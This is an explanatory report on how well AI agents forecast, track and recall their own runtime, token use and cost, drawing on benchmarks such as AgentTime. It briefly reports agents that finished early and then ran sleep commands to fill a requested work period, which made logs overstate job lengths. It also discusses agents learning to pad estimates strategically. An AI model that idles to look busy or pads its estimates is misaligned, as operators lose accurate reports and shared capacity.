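# How far operators can trust an AI agent's own estimates of time, tokens and compute

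## What operators ask agents to estimate, and what they do with the answer

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs or searching the web. Each step uses computing, and the operator is whoever runs the agent and pays for or allocates that computing. Before a task starts, the operator can ask the agent what the task will take. The agent might answer 15 minutes and 200,000 tokens, which are the fragments of words that models read and write and that vendors bill for. The operator uses the answer to decide whether to start the job, where to put it in the queue, how much capacity to hold for it, when to stop it if it runs on, and what to quote the customer. An error in the estimate can ruin one of these decisions without affecting another.

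### Minutes, tokens, dollars and machine-hours

The estimate depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software that passes the model its context (the text it works from), runs its tool calls, and starts and ends the session. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, are harnesses. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents judge and control their own runtime, counts the model and harness together as the agent. In its tests, runs of Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 took a median 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code, though the provider serving the model also changed, so the harness may not account for all of the difference. Old estimates may therefore not hold after an operator changes harness.

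The 15 minutes are wall-clock time, measured from handing over the task to the end of the session. That time is split between generating text, waiting for tools and starting up, in proportions that vary widely. Tool execution took 54 to 73 percent of the time for every model in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model accounted for 71 to 98 percent, and in *AgentCgroup* (2026) start-up alone took 31 to 48 percent. These results are probably compatible, since agents that mostly run code spend a larger share of their time waiting for tools than agents that mostly reason. Tool waits are also very uneven. On a web-browsing benchmark in *SPORK* (2026), the median wait was 1.19 seconds, but one wait in twenty lasted 70 seconds or more, so a few slow pages can determine how long a run takes without adding much to the token count.

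Input tokens grow faster than the number of calls, because the harness typically resends the whole history to the model at each step. If a run starts with L tokens of context and each of its n calls adds g more, the total input is nL + g·n(n − 1)/2. With 5,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 added per call, sixteen calls use 200,000 input tokens and thirty-two use 656,000. Doubling the number of calls may double the run's time, but here it more than triples the input tokens. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a system that forecasts token use from recorded runs, bases its method on the fact that every later call processes again whatever an earlier stretch of work added to the context.

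Of the 200,000 tokens in the sixteen-call run, only 20,000 are new text. The other 180,000 are repeats, and vendors charge much less for repeats if they still have the processed text in a cache. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists three rates per million tokens: $4 for fresh input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output. An estimate of 200,000 tokens could therefore mean four cents if they are all cached input or four dollars if they are all output. The input of the sixteen-call run costs about 14 cents with every repeat cached (including the surcharge for writing text into the cache) and 80 cents with no caching. Cached input can still cost the most in total because there is so much of it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) broke down the bills of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real software bugs and found that cached input was the largest item in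 dollars as well as in tokens.

How long a task takes can also affect what it costs. Anthropic's cheaper cache setting keeps text for five minutes, so if a test suite runs for ten, the operator may have to pay to process the whole history again on the next call. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges double for up to 2.5 times the output speed, and half price for batch jobs that can wait. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that the same use of resources costs different amounts under different prices and billing rules. An operator who wants a dollar estimate would do better to ask the agent for token counts by type and calculate the cost separately.

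Machine-hours are the number of machines a run holds multiplied by the hours it holds them, so fifteen minutes on four machines is one machine-hour. They need not track elapsed time. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) finds that an agent's running time and its demand on the local machine are not tightly coupled, which makes sense when the model runs elsewhere and the local machine sits idle between tool calls. Which hours are billed also depends on the contract. Anthropic charges $0.08 per session-hour for its managed agents, on top of tokens, and does not count time the session spends waiting for the user.

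### Before, during and after the run

A forecast is an estimate that the agent gives before starting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked an agent to forecast, in minutes, how long a task would take, then had it do the task in a separate session with no time limit. They call the time it takes without a limit its natural runtime. The separation matters because an agent has some control over how long it works. If it forecasts and does the task in the same session, the forecast may be accurate only because the agent aimed for it. Working for a requested length of time is a separate skill, and the agent that was best at it in their tests was not the best forecaster.

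A mid-run estimate concerns only what remains. Ouyang and colleagues define the updated total as confirmed use plus predicted remaining use, so an agent that has used 120,000 tokens and expects to need 80,000 more is estimating two fifths of the total. In *BAGEN*, a study of whether agents know what budget they still need, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents for lower and upper bounds on the remainder after every turn, and let them answer that the task had become impossible. That option is valuable because a single figure given at the start cannot show uncertainty or account for a repair that has since failed three times. Lin and colleagues collected these estimates by replaying recorded runs, because asking for them during the original runs would have added to the token use being studied.

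In a retrospective estimate, the agent states after a run how much time, compute or how many tokens the run used. Operators need this estimate the least of the three, because they can meter the run instead. At the end of a scripted run, Anthropic's Claude Code returns a record with the total cost, the total duration and, separately, the time spent on model calls. An operator who wants a clock outside the harness can copy Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, whose supervising program started a timer when it delivered the task and stopped it when the session ended. The agent could look up the time but not alter the recording.

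Operators can check an agent's estimate of what it has already used immediately, during or after a run, but they can check a forecast only once the job ends. Some forecasts they can never check properly. If an operator rejects a job because the forecast was too high, there is no run to compare it with. If a cap stops a job at 30 minutes, the operator learns only that it needed more than 30. A log of completed jobs will therefore leave out many of the worst underestimates, which can make the agent's forecasts look more accurate than they are.

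### How to say how wrong a number is

The table shows five invented runs, with estimates from two invented estimators. Estimator A always estimates 16 minutes. Estimator B's estimates are far too high, but they rise with the length of the job. The last column shows B's estimates divided by three.

| | Actual minutes | A | B | B ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Run 2 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 10 |
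| Run 3 | 16 | 16 | 45 | 15 |
| Run 4 | 32 | 16 | 100 | 33 |
| Run 5 | 64 | 16 | 200 | 67 |
| Total | 124 | 80 | 385 | 128 |
| Bias | | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Typical miss | | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Slope | | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Coverage | | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Bias is the geometric mean of the five ratios of estimate to actual (the fifth root of their product). A bias above 1 means overestimation. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so A has a bias of 1.0 even though only one of its estimates was right. The typical miss is the geometric mean of the factor by which each estimate is off in either direction. Half and double both count as 2, so errors don't cancel. The slope comes from fitting a line to the logarithms of estimate and actual. A slope of 1 means the estimates grow in proportion to the job, and a slope of 0 means the estimator gives the same guess for every job.

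Coverage applies to estimates given as ranges. If both estimators gave a range from half their figure to double it, each one's coverage would be the share of runs whose actual time fell inside its range. Coverage needs to be compared with the target coverage and considered alongside the width of the range, since "between a second and a year" would cover almost any run. Ouyang and colleagues aimed for 90 percent coverage and got 82 percent with ranges estimated before the task started. Lin and colleagues account for width by giving a range no credit if it misses the actual value and, if it contains the value, more credit the narrower it is.

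A's estimates are unbiased but nearly useless because they don't distinguish long jobs from short ones, while B's are badly biased but can be corrected by dividing them all by the same number. Real agents come close to both patterns. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Opus 4.8 forecast about an hour and a half for nearly every programming job, with a slope of 0.24, although its average forecast of 99 minutes was close to the actual average of 85. On a broader set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol forecast about three times too high, with a slope of 0.89. Sol's forecasts are more useful once corrected, provided that the factor of three also holds on the operator's own jobs. However, division doesn't correct for scatter around the line, and real agents have much more scatter than B.

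### Three reasons for a wrong number

An agent's estimate may be wrong because the agent lacks information, such as how large the code base is, how slowly the tests run, or how fast its provider generates text. More information or a record of past runs can in principle reduce this kind of error.

Some of the error would remain even if the agent knew the task perfectly, because it does not do the same job the same way twice. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. The most expensive run of a problem cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and the largest gap was a factor of thirty. This variation limits how accurate a single estimate can be. If a job uses 100,000 tokens half the time and 200,000 the other half, the best single estimate, judged by ratios, is about 141,000, which is off by a factor of 1.41 every time. A range is a more sensible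 estimate for such a job, and operators can find out how wide it should be by running a few jobs more than once.

Estimates can also be strategic. A user who wants a job to start early has a reason to coax a low estimate from the agent, while a vendor that wants to come in under its quote has a reason to prefer a high one. An agent whose training rewarded the consequences of its estimates could learn either habit. In a table of forecasts and actuals, padding (asking for more than one expects to need) looks the same as honest overestimation. The difference is that a strategic estimate changes when its consequences change, even if the task stays the same. The prompt in *AgentTime* attached no consequence to the answer, so its high forecasts are not evidence of strategy, but they also don't rule it out for an operator whose queue does attach one. A correction learned from past runs works on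 consistent honest errors, but someone who knows about the correction can offset it by padding more.

### Five uses, and what each needs from the number

Bai and colleagues list what cost forecasts would make possible: early warnings, budget caps, asking for the user's approval before an expensive run, and clearer price tiers. If we include the needs of a shared machine, operators have five uses for a forecast: deciding whether to admit a job, scheduling it among others, reserving capacity for it, capping it, and charging for it.

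Ordering jobs requires the least accuracy. A scheduler that runs short jobs first needs only the ranking, and multiplying every estimate by three doesn't change the ranking. Estimator B would rank jobs perfectly without correction, while A could not rank them at all. But the factor has to be the same for every job in the queue. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put the bias of GPT-5.6 Sol at about 3 and that of Fable 5.1 at about 1.3. With those factors, a 10-minute Sol job enters the queue as 30 minutes and a 20-minute Fable job as 26, so the longer job goes first. An operator with several agents therefore has to correct each agent's estimates separately, even if only the ranking matters.

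Admission and charging both depend on the scale of the estimates. An operator decides whether to admit a job by comparing its cost with the value of the result, so an error matters mainly when the two are close. A job worth $50 with a forecast cost of $2 is worth starting even if the forecast is three times too low. The decision also depends on the chance of success, because a failed run costs money too. Charging requires more accuracy. An operator who quotes fixed prices gains on some jobs and loses on others, so the total has to be right. A's bias is a perfect 1.0, but its five estimates add up to 80 minutes against an actual 124, so an operator who based quotes on them would have undercharged by more than a third. Long jobs dominate a total but not an average of ratios, so the ratio of the totals is the figure to use for pricing.

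Reserving and capping both depend on how much the largest runs use. A reservation sets capacity aside based on the estimate. If it equals the typical run, about half of all runs will exceed it, and if it is large enough for the worst run, most of it will usually sit idle. A cap is a limit that something outside the agent enforces, such as the dollar limit that Anthropic lets an operator set when creating an agent session. It protects the budget even if the estimate is wrong, but a cap set too low stops a run that might have succeeded, after the operator has paid for most of it. For both purposes, the operator needs an estimate like "under 40 minutes, nine times in ten" rather than "15 minutes", and a record of how often such estimates have held.

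## Experiments on time: forecasting a run, recalling it and working to a set duration

Most of the direct evidence about agents and wall-clock time comes from *AgentTime*, which has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The shortest are multiple-choice science questions, and the longest include rebuilding a program from scratch, reproducing a research paper and training a small language model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the tasks' time limits and started every run in a fresh container, with the timer outside it. They tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. All three ran at maximum reasoning effort, the setting at which a model thinks longest before answering. Each agent forecast how long tasks would take it, estimated how long finished runs had taken, and tried to work for as long as the researchers asked.

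### Forecasting the natural runtime

These are the results over all 222 tasks, with each forecast and its natural run in separate sessions:

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median natural runtime | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Bias | 1.3 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Typical miss | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
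| Slope | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 95% interval for the slope | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 1.01 | 0.97 to 1.29 |

People usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but these agents overestimated. Fable forecast most accurately, probably in large part because it is the slowest of the three. All three agents had the same median forecast, although Sol finished the median task in less than half of Fable's time. If the agents had known their own pace, their forecasts would have differed too. Sol's bias of 3 therefore seems to come more from its speed than from anything unusual about its forecasts.

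The scatter around the bias is similar for all three. If the errors are roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the table implies that Sol's typical miss would be a factor of about 2.6 with the bias divided out, against 2.5 for Fable and 2.8 for Astra. Even after that correction, a run that Sol forecast at 15 minutes would have only about a three-in-five chance of taking between 6 and 39 minutes. A few answers were also unusable for scheduling. Astra forecast 80 hours for one task, and Fable forecast zero minutes for two tasks and gave no number for six others.

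The preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko shows even more clearly how an agent can look accurate by luck. They used jobs from ProgramBench, in which the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a new implementation without internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast about an hour and a half for nearly every job, and GPT-5.5 did the same for most of them. Opus's runs happened to average 85 minutes, so 64 percent of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5 minutes, and only 1 percent of its forecasts were that close. On the jobs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were too high by about as much as GPT-5.5's.

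The overestimates are larger for very short jobs. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave models 68 tasks lasting between 1 and 90 seconds, such as fixing a bug, summarizing a document or writing a haiku. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Garikaparthi's summary figure, an overestimate by a factor of 4 to 7, covers only these two OpenAI models. The two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to guess too low, with median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their forecasts had almost no correlation with the actual times.

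Those 68 tasks were single responses, not agent runs. Garikaparthi also tried six small jobs in which the model could run commands and edit files. GPT-5 finished all six in 41 to 75 seconds, after forecasts that were 6 to 26 times too high. GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret because four of its six runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, which looks like a time limit cutting them off. Its forecasts for those four were between 0.4 and 2 times the recorded time, but that is weak evidence of accuracy if the runs were cut off.

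The bias depends heavily on reasoning effort. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's effort from minimal to high, its median ratio fell from 7.8 to 3.8, probably because the responses took longer and so came closer to the forecasts, which were too long. If the same holds for newer agents, the biases in the table, all measured at maximum effort, are too low for agents run at lower effort.

### Telling long jobs from short ones

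On ProgramBench the slopes were 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.89 to 1.12 in the main study. At a slope of 0.24, a job that takes twice as long gets a forecast only 18 percent higher, compared with 85 percent higher at 0.89. For an operator who wants to run short jobs first, the ProgramBench forecasts would be a poor guide and the main study's a fairly good one.

Part of the difference probably comes from the range of task lengths. Opus's ProgramBench runs lasted from 10 to 177 minutes and GPT-5.5's from 5 to 38, whereas the main study mixes questions that take about a minute with jobs that can take hours. A narrow range lowers the measured slope even if the forecasts are good, because the same job takes a different time on each run. Suppose the forecasts rise with a job's expected runtime with slope b. Let V be the variance of expected runtimes between jobs, on a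 logarithmic scale, and N the variance between repeated runs of one job. The slope against the actual runtime is then

b × V / (V + N).

Suppose a forecaster has a perfect b of 1 and repeated runs typically vary by a factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation). The measured slope is 0.94 if the jobs themselves vary by a factor of 5, but 0.5 if they vary by a factor of only 1.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured N for ProgramBench runtimes, but they show that a slope of 0.24 is weaker evidence of a flat guess than it seems. But a narrow range of job lengths can't explain why two agents, one five times as fast as the other, both settled on an hour and a half.

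The studies also differed in when the agent had to give its estimate. In the first ProgramBench study, the agent had to print it as the first line of output, before doing the job in the same session. If the agents then tried to match their own estimates, it didn't help much, as GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and stopped after 17.5. In a follow-up with Opus 5 and Sol, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents forecast better when they can look at more before answering. Using separate sessions, they gave the agents the task text alone, then the documentation as well, and then a sandbox where they could try things out. More information did not consistently reduce the error, and it made Sol's forecasts longer.

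The models also differed in how long they ran. In the follow-up, Sol usually stopped after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of the program, while Opus 5 took a median of 93 minutes and varied more. Forecasts can hardly rise with runtime when runtime barely changes. The tasks, the models and the timing of the question all changed between the first ProgramBench study and the main one, so we can't tell from the data how much each contributed. An operator whose jobs are all of one kind should expect slopes closer to those from ProgramBench.

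Garikaparthi also tested ranking directly by asking models which of two tasks would take them longer. On randomly chosen pairs, they were almost always right. The tasks in those pairs often differed in length by a factor of two to four, which is also common in real queues. Garikaparthi considered this too easy and picked 26 pairs that were harder to rank, including 11 in which the task labelled harder took less time. GPT-5 got 2 of those 11 right, or 18 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

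Garikaparthi concludes that the model bases its answers on how difficult a task sounds. This seems plausible, since one task on a legal document took 9 seconds while a supposedly easier analogy task took 20. But the evidence is thin, because the two durations in some of the 11 pairs differ by a tenth of a second, and the other three models scored between 45 and 55 percent. If all four models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring as low as GPT-5 would be about one in eight. The 18 percent also doesn't estimate how often a real queue would end up in the wrong order, because the pairs were chosen to be misleading. The nearly perfect score on random pairs is more relevant to ordering jobs.

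### Recalling a finished run

After a run, the agent has much more to go on. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished natural runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how many minutes its run had taken, under five conditions that successively removed information:

| Condition | What the agent had |
|---|---|
| Oracle | The finished session, its usual tools and a tool that returns the elapsed time |
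| Native | The finished session and its usual tools |
| Context-only | The finished session, with all tools switched off |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the logs, including the model's reasoning |
| Scrubbed | The same transcript without timestamps, other time cues or the reasoning |

The answers were almost exact with the elapsed-time tool. Their accuracy changed little through the next three conditions and got much worse only in the last, when Sol's typical miss rose from 1.07 to 5.38 and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 scrubbed answers, so the researchers asked it again for a best guess.

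So the agents mostly relied on recorded times. Every transcript that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined contained some, such as a test report that ended with the number of seconds it took, or file listings with dates from early and late in the run. Many agents searched their own transcripts for them. This is a good way to answer the question, but its accuracy depends on what the harness records.

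The last condition may exaggerate how much depends on the clock readings, since it removed the reasoning as well. On a science question the reasoning is nearly the whole run, and without it the transcript of a ten-minute run may look much like that of a one-minute run. Most of the error for Sol and Astra in the scrubbed condition came from science questions. Without those, the typical misses were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. That is still fairly good for agents with no clock, and the length of the transcript may account for it. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events in the transcript correlated with runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own estimates after the run correlated with it at 0.86 and 0.48.

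Garikaparthi tested recall of durations with no timing information in view, and the answers were poor. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for responses that took 8 seconds, and it answered "30 seconds" for the jobs that ran for ten minutes.

### Working for a set time

For the third skill, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added an instruction to each task asking the agent to work for a full stated period. They ran each task three separate times with different requested durations, each typically four times the previous one (5, 20 and 80 minutes, for example). Across the benchmark, the requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The agent could run past the requested time, up to a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest requested duration. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5 percent of the requested duration.

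| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical miss | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times more | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Astra's 63 percent understates how well it works to a set duration. In most of its misses, it finished a task's shortest request late, typically by about 15 percent. On a 75-second request, the 5 percent margin is less than four seconds, and a single step can take longer than that.

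Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of the duration requested. It overran 79 percent of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89 percent of the longest, where its median run used about 30 percent of the requested time. It worked longer when asked to if the task always left more to do. On one open-ended optimization problem, it worked for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 minutes when asked for 40 and 61 minutes when asked for 150.

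Fable's result could be due to its harness, since only Fable ran in Claude Code. To check, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks and compared 98 runs of each with the originals. Fable's on-time runs fell from 5 to 1, and Astra's from 60 to 26. Part of Astra's drop may be due to the provider, because the swapped runs went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model vendors. In both harnesses, Astra's runtimes still rose much more with the requested duration than Fable's did. Within each task, the slope of runtime on requested duration differed by about 0.7 between the models and by only about 0.15 between the harnesses.

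Fable tends to do most of its thinking before it first checks a clock and then count the requested time from that check, which explains some of its overruns. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered at 15 minutes.

Astra was the best at keeping to a set duration, while Fable was the worst at that but had the lowest typical miss in forecasting. The rankings can differ because the two tasks require different things. To keep to a set duration, an agent only needs to check the clock now and then and stop when the time is up. It can correct an early misjudgment later in the run, and it doesn't have to know how long the task needs. A forecaster gets no such feedback. It has to know how much work there is, how slow the tools are, how fast it will generate text, and when it will consider the job finished. Sol's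 habit of stopping after thirty minutes on ProgramBench shows that when an agent considers the job finished can affect the length of a run more than the work itself does.

An operator with an agent like Astra could therefore skip forecasting and give the agent a set amount of time. The loss in quality may be small. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared each task's scores at the longest and shortest durations requested, the longest typically being 16 times the shortest. The longest request produced the same score on nearly two thirds of the tasks and a higher score on only about a quarter. But the loss can be large on some tasks. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked to work for 60.

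If a slot is too long, an agent can finish on time without working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on agentic tasks. In 11 of them, the agent was still doing real work near the end, meaning it was changing its result or had a necessary job running. In 24 it was re-checking work it had already done, which may or may not be useful, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. Sol ran a sleep command in 3 of 13 such runs, and Fable did real work in all 4 of its on-time runs. Across all 158 Astra runs with a readable, timestamped transcript, including closed-book questions and runs that missed their time, the agent ran a sleep command in 14 and re-checked its work in 74.

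The agents had been told to work for the full period, so sleeping breaks that instruction, though understandably when no work is left. It is also wasteful on a shared machine, because a sleeping agent uses few tokens but still occupies its container and hardware. If an operator asks for an hour of work and the agent sleeps for forty minutes of it, the log will also misleadingly show a job that takes an hour, and a forecast based on that log will be too long. Telling agents to stop when they finish and say so would probably serve most operators better, though the experiment tested only the instruction to work for the full period.

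### Possible causes of the wrong forecasts

The most popular explanation is that models learned durations from text about people. Their training text included many accounts of programmers spending two weeks on a feature and, until recently, almost none of an agent doing it in ten minutes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested a version of this explanation across 4,100 fresh sessions with Fable 5 and Sol, varying whether they asked how long a task would take the model or a skilled human professional. Fable's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For a rewrite of LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 for a human.

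The agents are therefore not simply quoting human durations, but they may be starting from them and adjusting too little. Sol's estimates for humans were three times its estimates for itself, and in the main study its estimates for itself were three times too high. If these results can be combined despite coming from different sets of tasks, Sol's forecasts lie about halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between its estimates of human time and the time it actually takes. Neither agent claimed to be faster than a person on short tasks, while both claimed to be about ten times as fast on long ones, which would also fit this explanation. The explanation does not account for OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, which were also trained on human text but guessed too low.

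In the same experiment, replacing "complete" with "finish" in the question moved the estimates by 7 to 11 percent. That is small compared with the other errors, but an operator who wants to use past forecasts to correct new ones should keep the wording fixed, and should certainly never change whose time the question asks about.

Another possible cause is that the model doesn't know how fast it runs. The time to generate a response is the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds per token, and tools add to that. Models seem to understand that more tokens take longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, showed six models two responses of different lengths and asked which had taken longer to generate. The models were right 67 to 92 percent of the time, and 93 to 100 percent when they also saw the token counts. But the time per token depends on the hardware,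 the load and the provider, and the model can't work it out from the prompt.

This fits the results on time reasonably well, and would explain why three agents with different natural runtimes shared a median forecast of 15 minutes. Garikaparthi found a similar gap when switching on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, which produced three to five times as many tokens. The median ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.59, as if the model had not allowed for the time its thinking would take. Expecting to write too much also seems an unlikely reason for agents to overestimate time, since Bai and colleagues found that agents tend to underestimate their tokens.

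If the problem is that agents don't know their generation speed, a fast mode like the one Anthropic sells for Opus 5.5 could raise an agent's bias from 1.3 to more than 3 without any change in its forecasts. But an unknown speed that is the same for every job mostly shifts all the forecasts by a common factor, so it can't account for the scatter of 2.5 to 2.8 that remains once the bias is removed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say that their experiments don't distinguish between the explanations. They leave it to future work to test whether agents forecast better when they know their generation speed, which would be an inexpensive experiment.

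Clock readings matter once a run has started. In Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, pairs of agents negotiated under a strict deadline. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 4 percent of its deals when told the deadline only at the start, and 32 percent when shown the remaining time at every turn. It closed nearly all of them when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, so it clearly knew how to negotiate. An agent can count the turns in its context, but it can't count minutes that way.

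But an agent that has a clock reading may not use it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses "temporal blindness" to mean failing to account for the time that passes between messages. The researchers wrote conversations in which an agent had looked something up, such as a share price, and the user asked about it again after a short or long gap. People judged whether the agent should look it up again. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models agreed with the human judgment just over 55 percent of the time, on a measure where guessing gives 50 percent. With timestamps, no model did better than 65 percent. Fewer than 4 percent of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces mentioned a timestamp.

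This seems to contradict the nearly exact recall in *AgentTime*. The models in the two studies are about a year apart, which may explain part of the difference, but the wording of the question probably explains more. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how many minutes had passed, which prompted the agent to look for a clock, while Cheng and colleagues left the model to infer that time mattered. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in more recent models. The agents reliably checked the date and sometimes noted in their reasoning that an appointment had passed, but then told the user how to prepare for it. They stopped making this mistake when the prompt stated that the date had passed. An operator who wants an agent to keep to a deadline is therefore safer having the harness calculate the time remaining and give it to the agent at each step.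 Training may also help. It produced large improvements in small open models in Cheng and colleagues' study, whereas a general reminder in the prompt to be aware of elapsed time did almost nothing.

None of this helps much with forecasts, because a run has no clock readings before it starts. To forecast better, an agent would need readings from earlier runs.

Copying the numbers in the tables into a scheduler would be risky. Each agent in *AgentTime* ran each task only once per condition, presumably because the whole study cost about $93,000. The averages over 222 tasks are enough to show that Sol overestimates more than Fable, but a single run of a task can't show whether the forecast was bad or the run was unusual. The three main agents come from two companies, they all ran at maximum effort, and their runtimes depended on how fast the providers were serving them at the time. An operator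 with a different model, a lower effort setting or a slower provider should expect a different bias, and can measure it only by running jobs.

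## Experiments on tokens and money: forecasts before a run and estimates during it

Agents usually overestimate how many minutes they will need but underestimate how many tokens. Most of the evidence on token forecasts comes from an experiment that Bai and colleagues published in April 2026. They used 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public code repositories, each with tests that check whether a fix works. They ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in OpenHands, a harness for coding agents. All eight are older than the three main agents in *AgentTime*.

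### Forecasting after a look at the code

To get the forecasts, Bai and colleagues put the same agent in the same repository and told it not to fix the bug, only to estimate how many tokens a fix would use. The agent could search the code, read files and run the existing tests. It then had to estimate input and output tokens for each stage of the work, such as first reading, debugging and verification, and add them up. The prompt contained a worked example in which an agent inspects a large code base and forecasts 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. Each model made three forecasts per bug.

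The forecasts were only weakly related to actual use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect straight-line relation. Input tokens were generally harder to forecast than output tokens. Kimi K2 was the exception, with the highest correlation for input, 0.38. If forecasts and actual use both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 would put about 63 percent of random pairs of jobs in the right order, compared with 50 percent by chance. That may be enough to flag jobs that are likely to be expensive, but a queue sorted by these forecasts would still have more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

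An operator might rank tasks by token use about as well without asking the agent. For SWE-bench Verified, experts estimated how long each bug would take a developer, using a few time bands. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.32 between these bands and the tokens that agents used, or roughly two thirds of pairs in the right order, leaving ties aside. The bands were about as good a guide to ordering as the agents' best forecasts, even though the experts were estimating human time. The comparison isn't exact, because the measures differ and the agents had to forecast their own use.

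Chance differences between runs probably explain little of the weak correlation. The average gap between runs of the same problem was only about a factor of 2, and the thirtyfold gap was the most extreme case among 500 problems and eight models. If costs are roughly lognormal, an average gap of 2 over four runs means that a single run typically differs from the job's usual cost by a factor of about 1.3. A forecaster who knew the usual cost of every job would therefore do quite well. The thirtyfold gap matters more for setting caps, because a few runs cost far more than the usual spread would predict, and Bai and colleagues found that the spread was widest on the most expensive problems.

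Forecasting also uses tokens, because the agent has to inspect the code first. With Sonnet 4.5, a forecast cost 0.32 times as much as the task, and with GPT-5.2 less than 0.06 times. With the older Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, it cost more than twice as much as the task, and those two models still weren't the most accurate.

An operator who had Sonnet 4.5 forecast every job would add about a third to the bill. To break even, the operator would have to turn away jobs that made up about a third of spending, and would lose whatever those jobs were worth. Some of the added cost is probably for duplicated work, because a forecasting session repeats much of the setup and code exploration that took 40 percent of the rounds in Sonnet 4.5's ordinary runs. Letting the agent go straight from inspecting the code to fixing it would avoid paying for that work twice.

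### Why the token forecasts are too low

Every model underestimated both its input and output tokens. The gap was larger for input, where the forecasts stayed within a narrow range even as actual use rose into the millions. One likely reason is that the forecasts left out the history that the harness resends with every call.

Suppose a run takes 40 calls, starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 per call. The total input is

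40 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (40 × 39 / 2) = 1,960,000 tokens.

If the model read each token only once, the total would be about 90,000. An agent that only adds up the lengths of the files it must read would therefore forecast a total that is too low by a factor of about 22. An agent that allows for re-reading but expects 20 calls instead of 40 would forecast 580,000 tokens, which is too low by a factor of 3.4.

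The prompt that Bai and colleagues used did little to prevent this. It defined input as all tokens sent to the model, which includes the repeats, but never mentioned that the history is sent again. For one stage, its worked example lists about 130,000 tokens of files to read and then gives 450,000 input tokens without explaining the difference. An agent would have had to know already how harnesses work to infer the reason.

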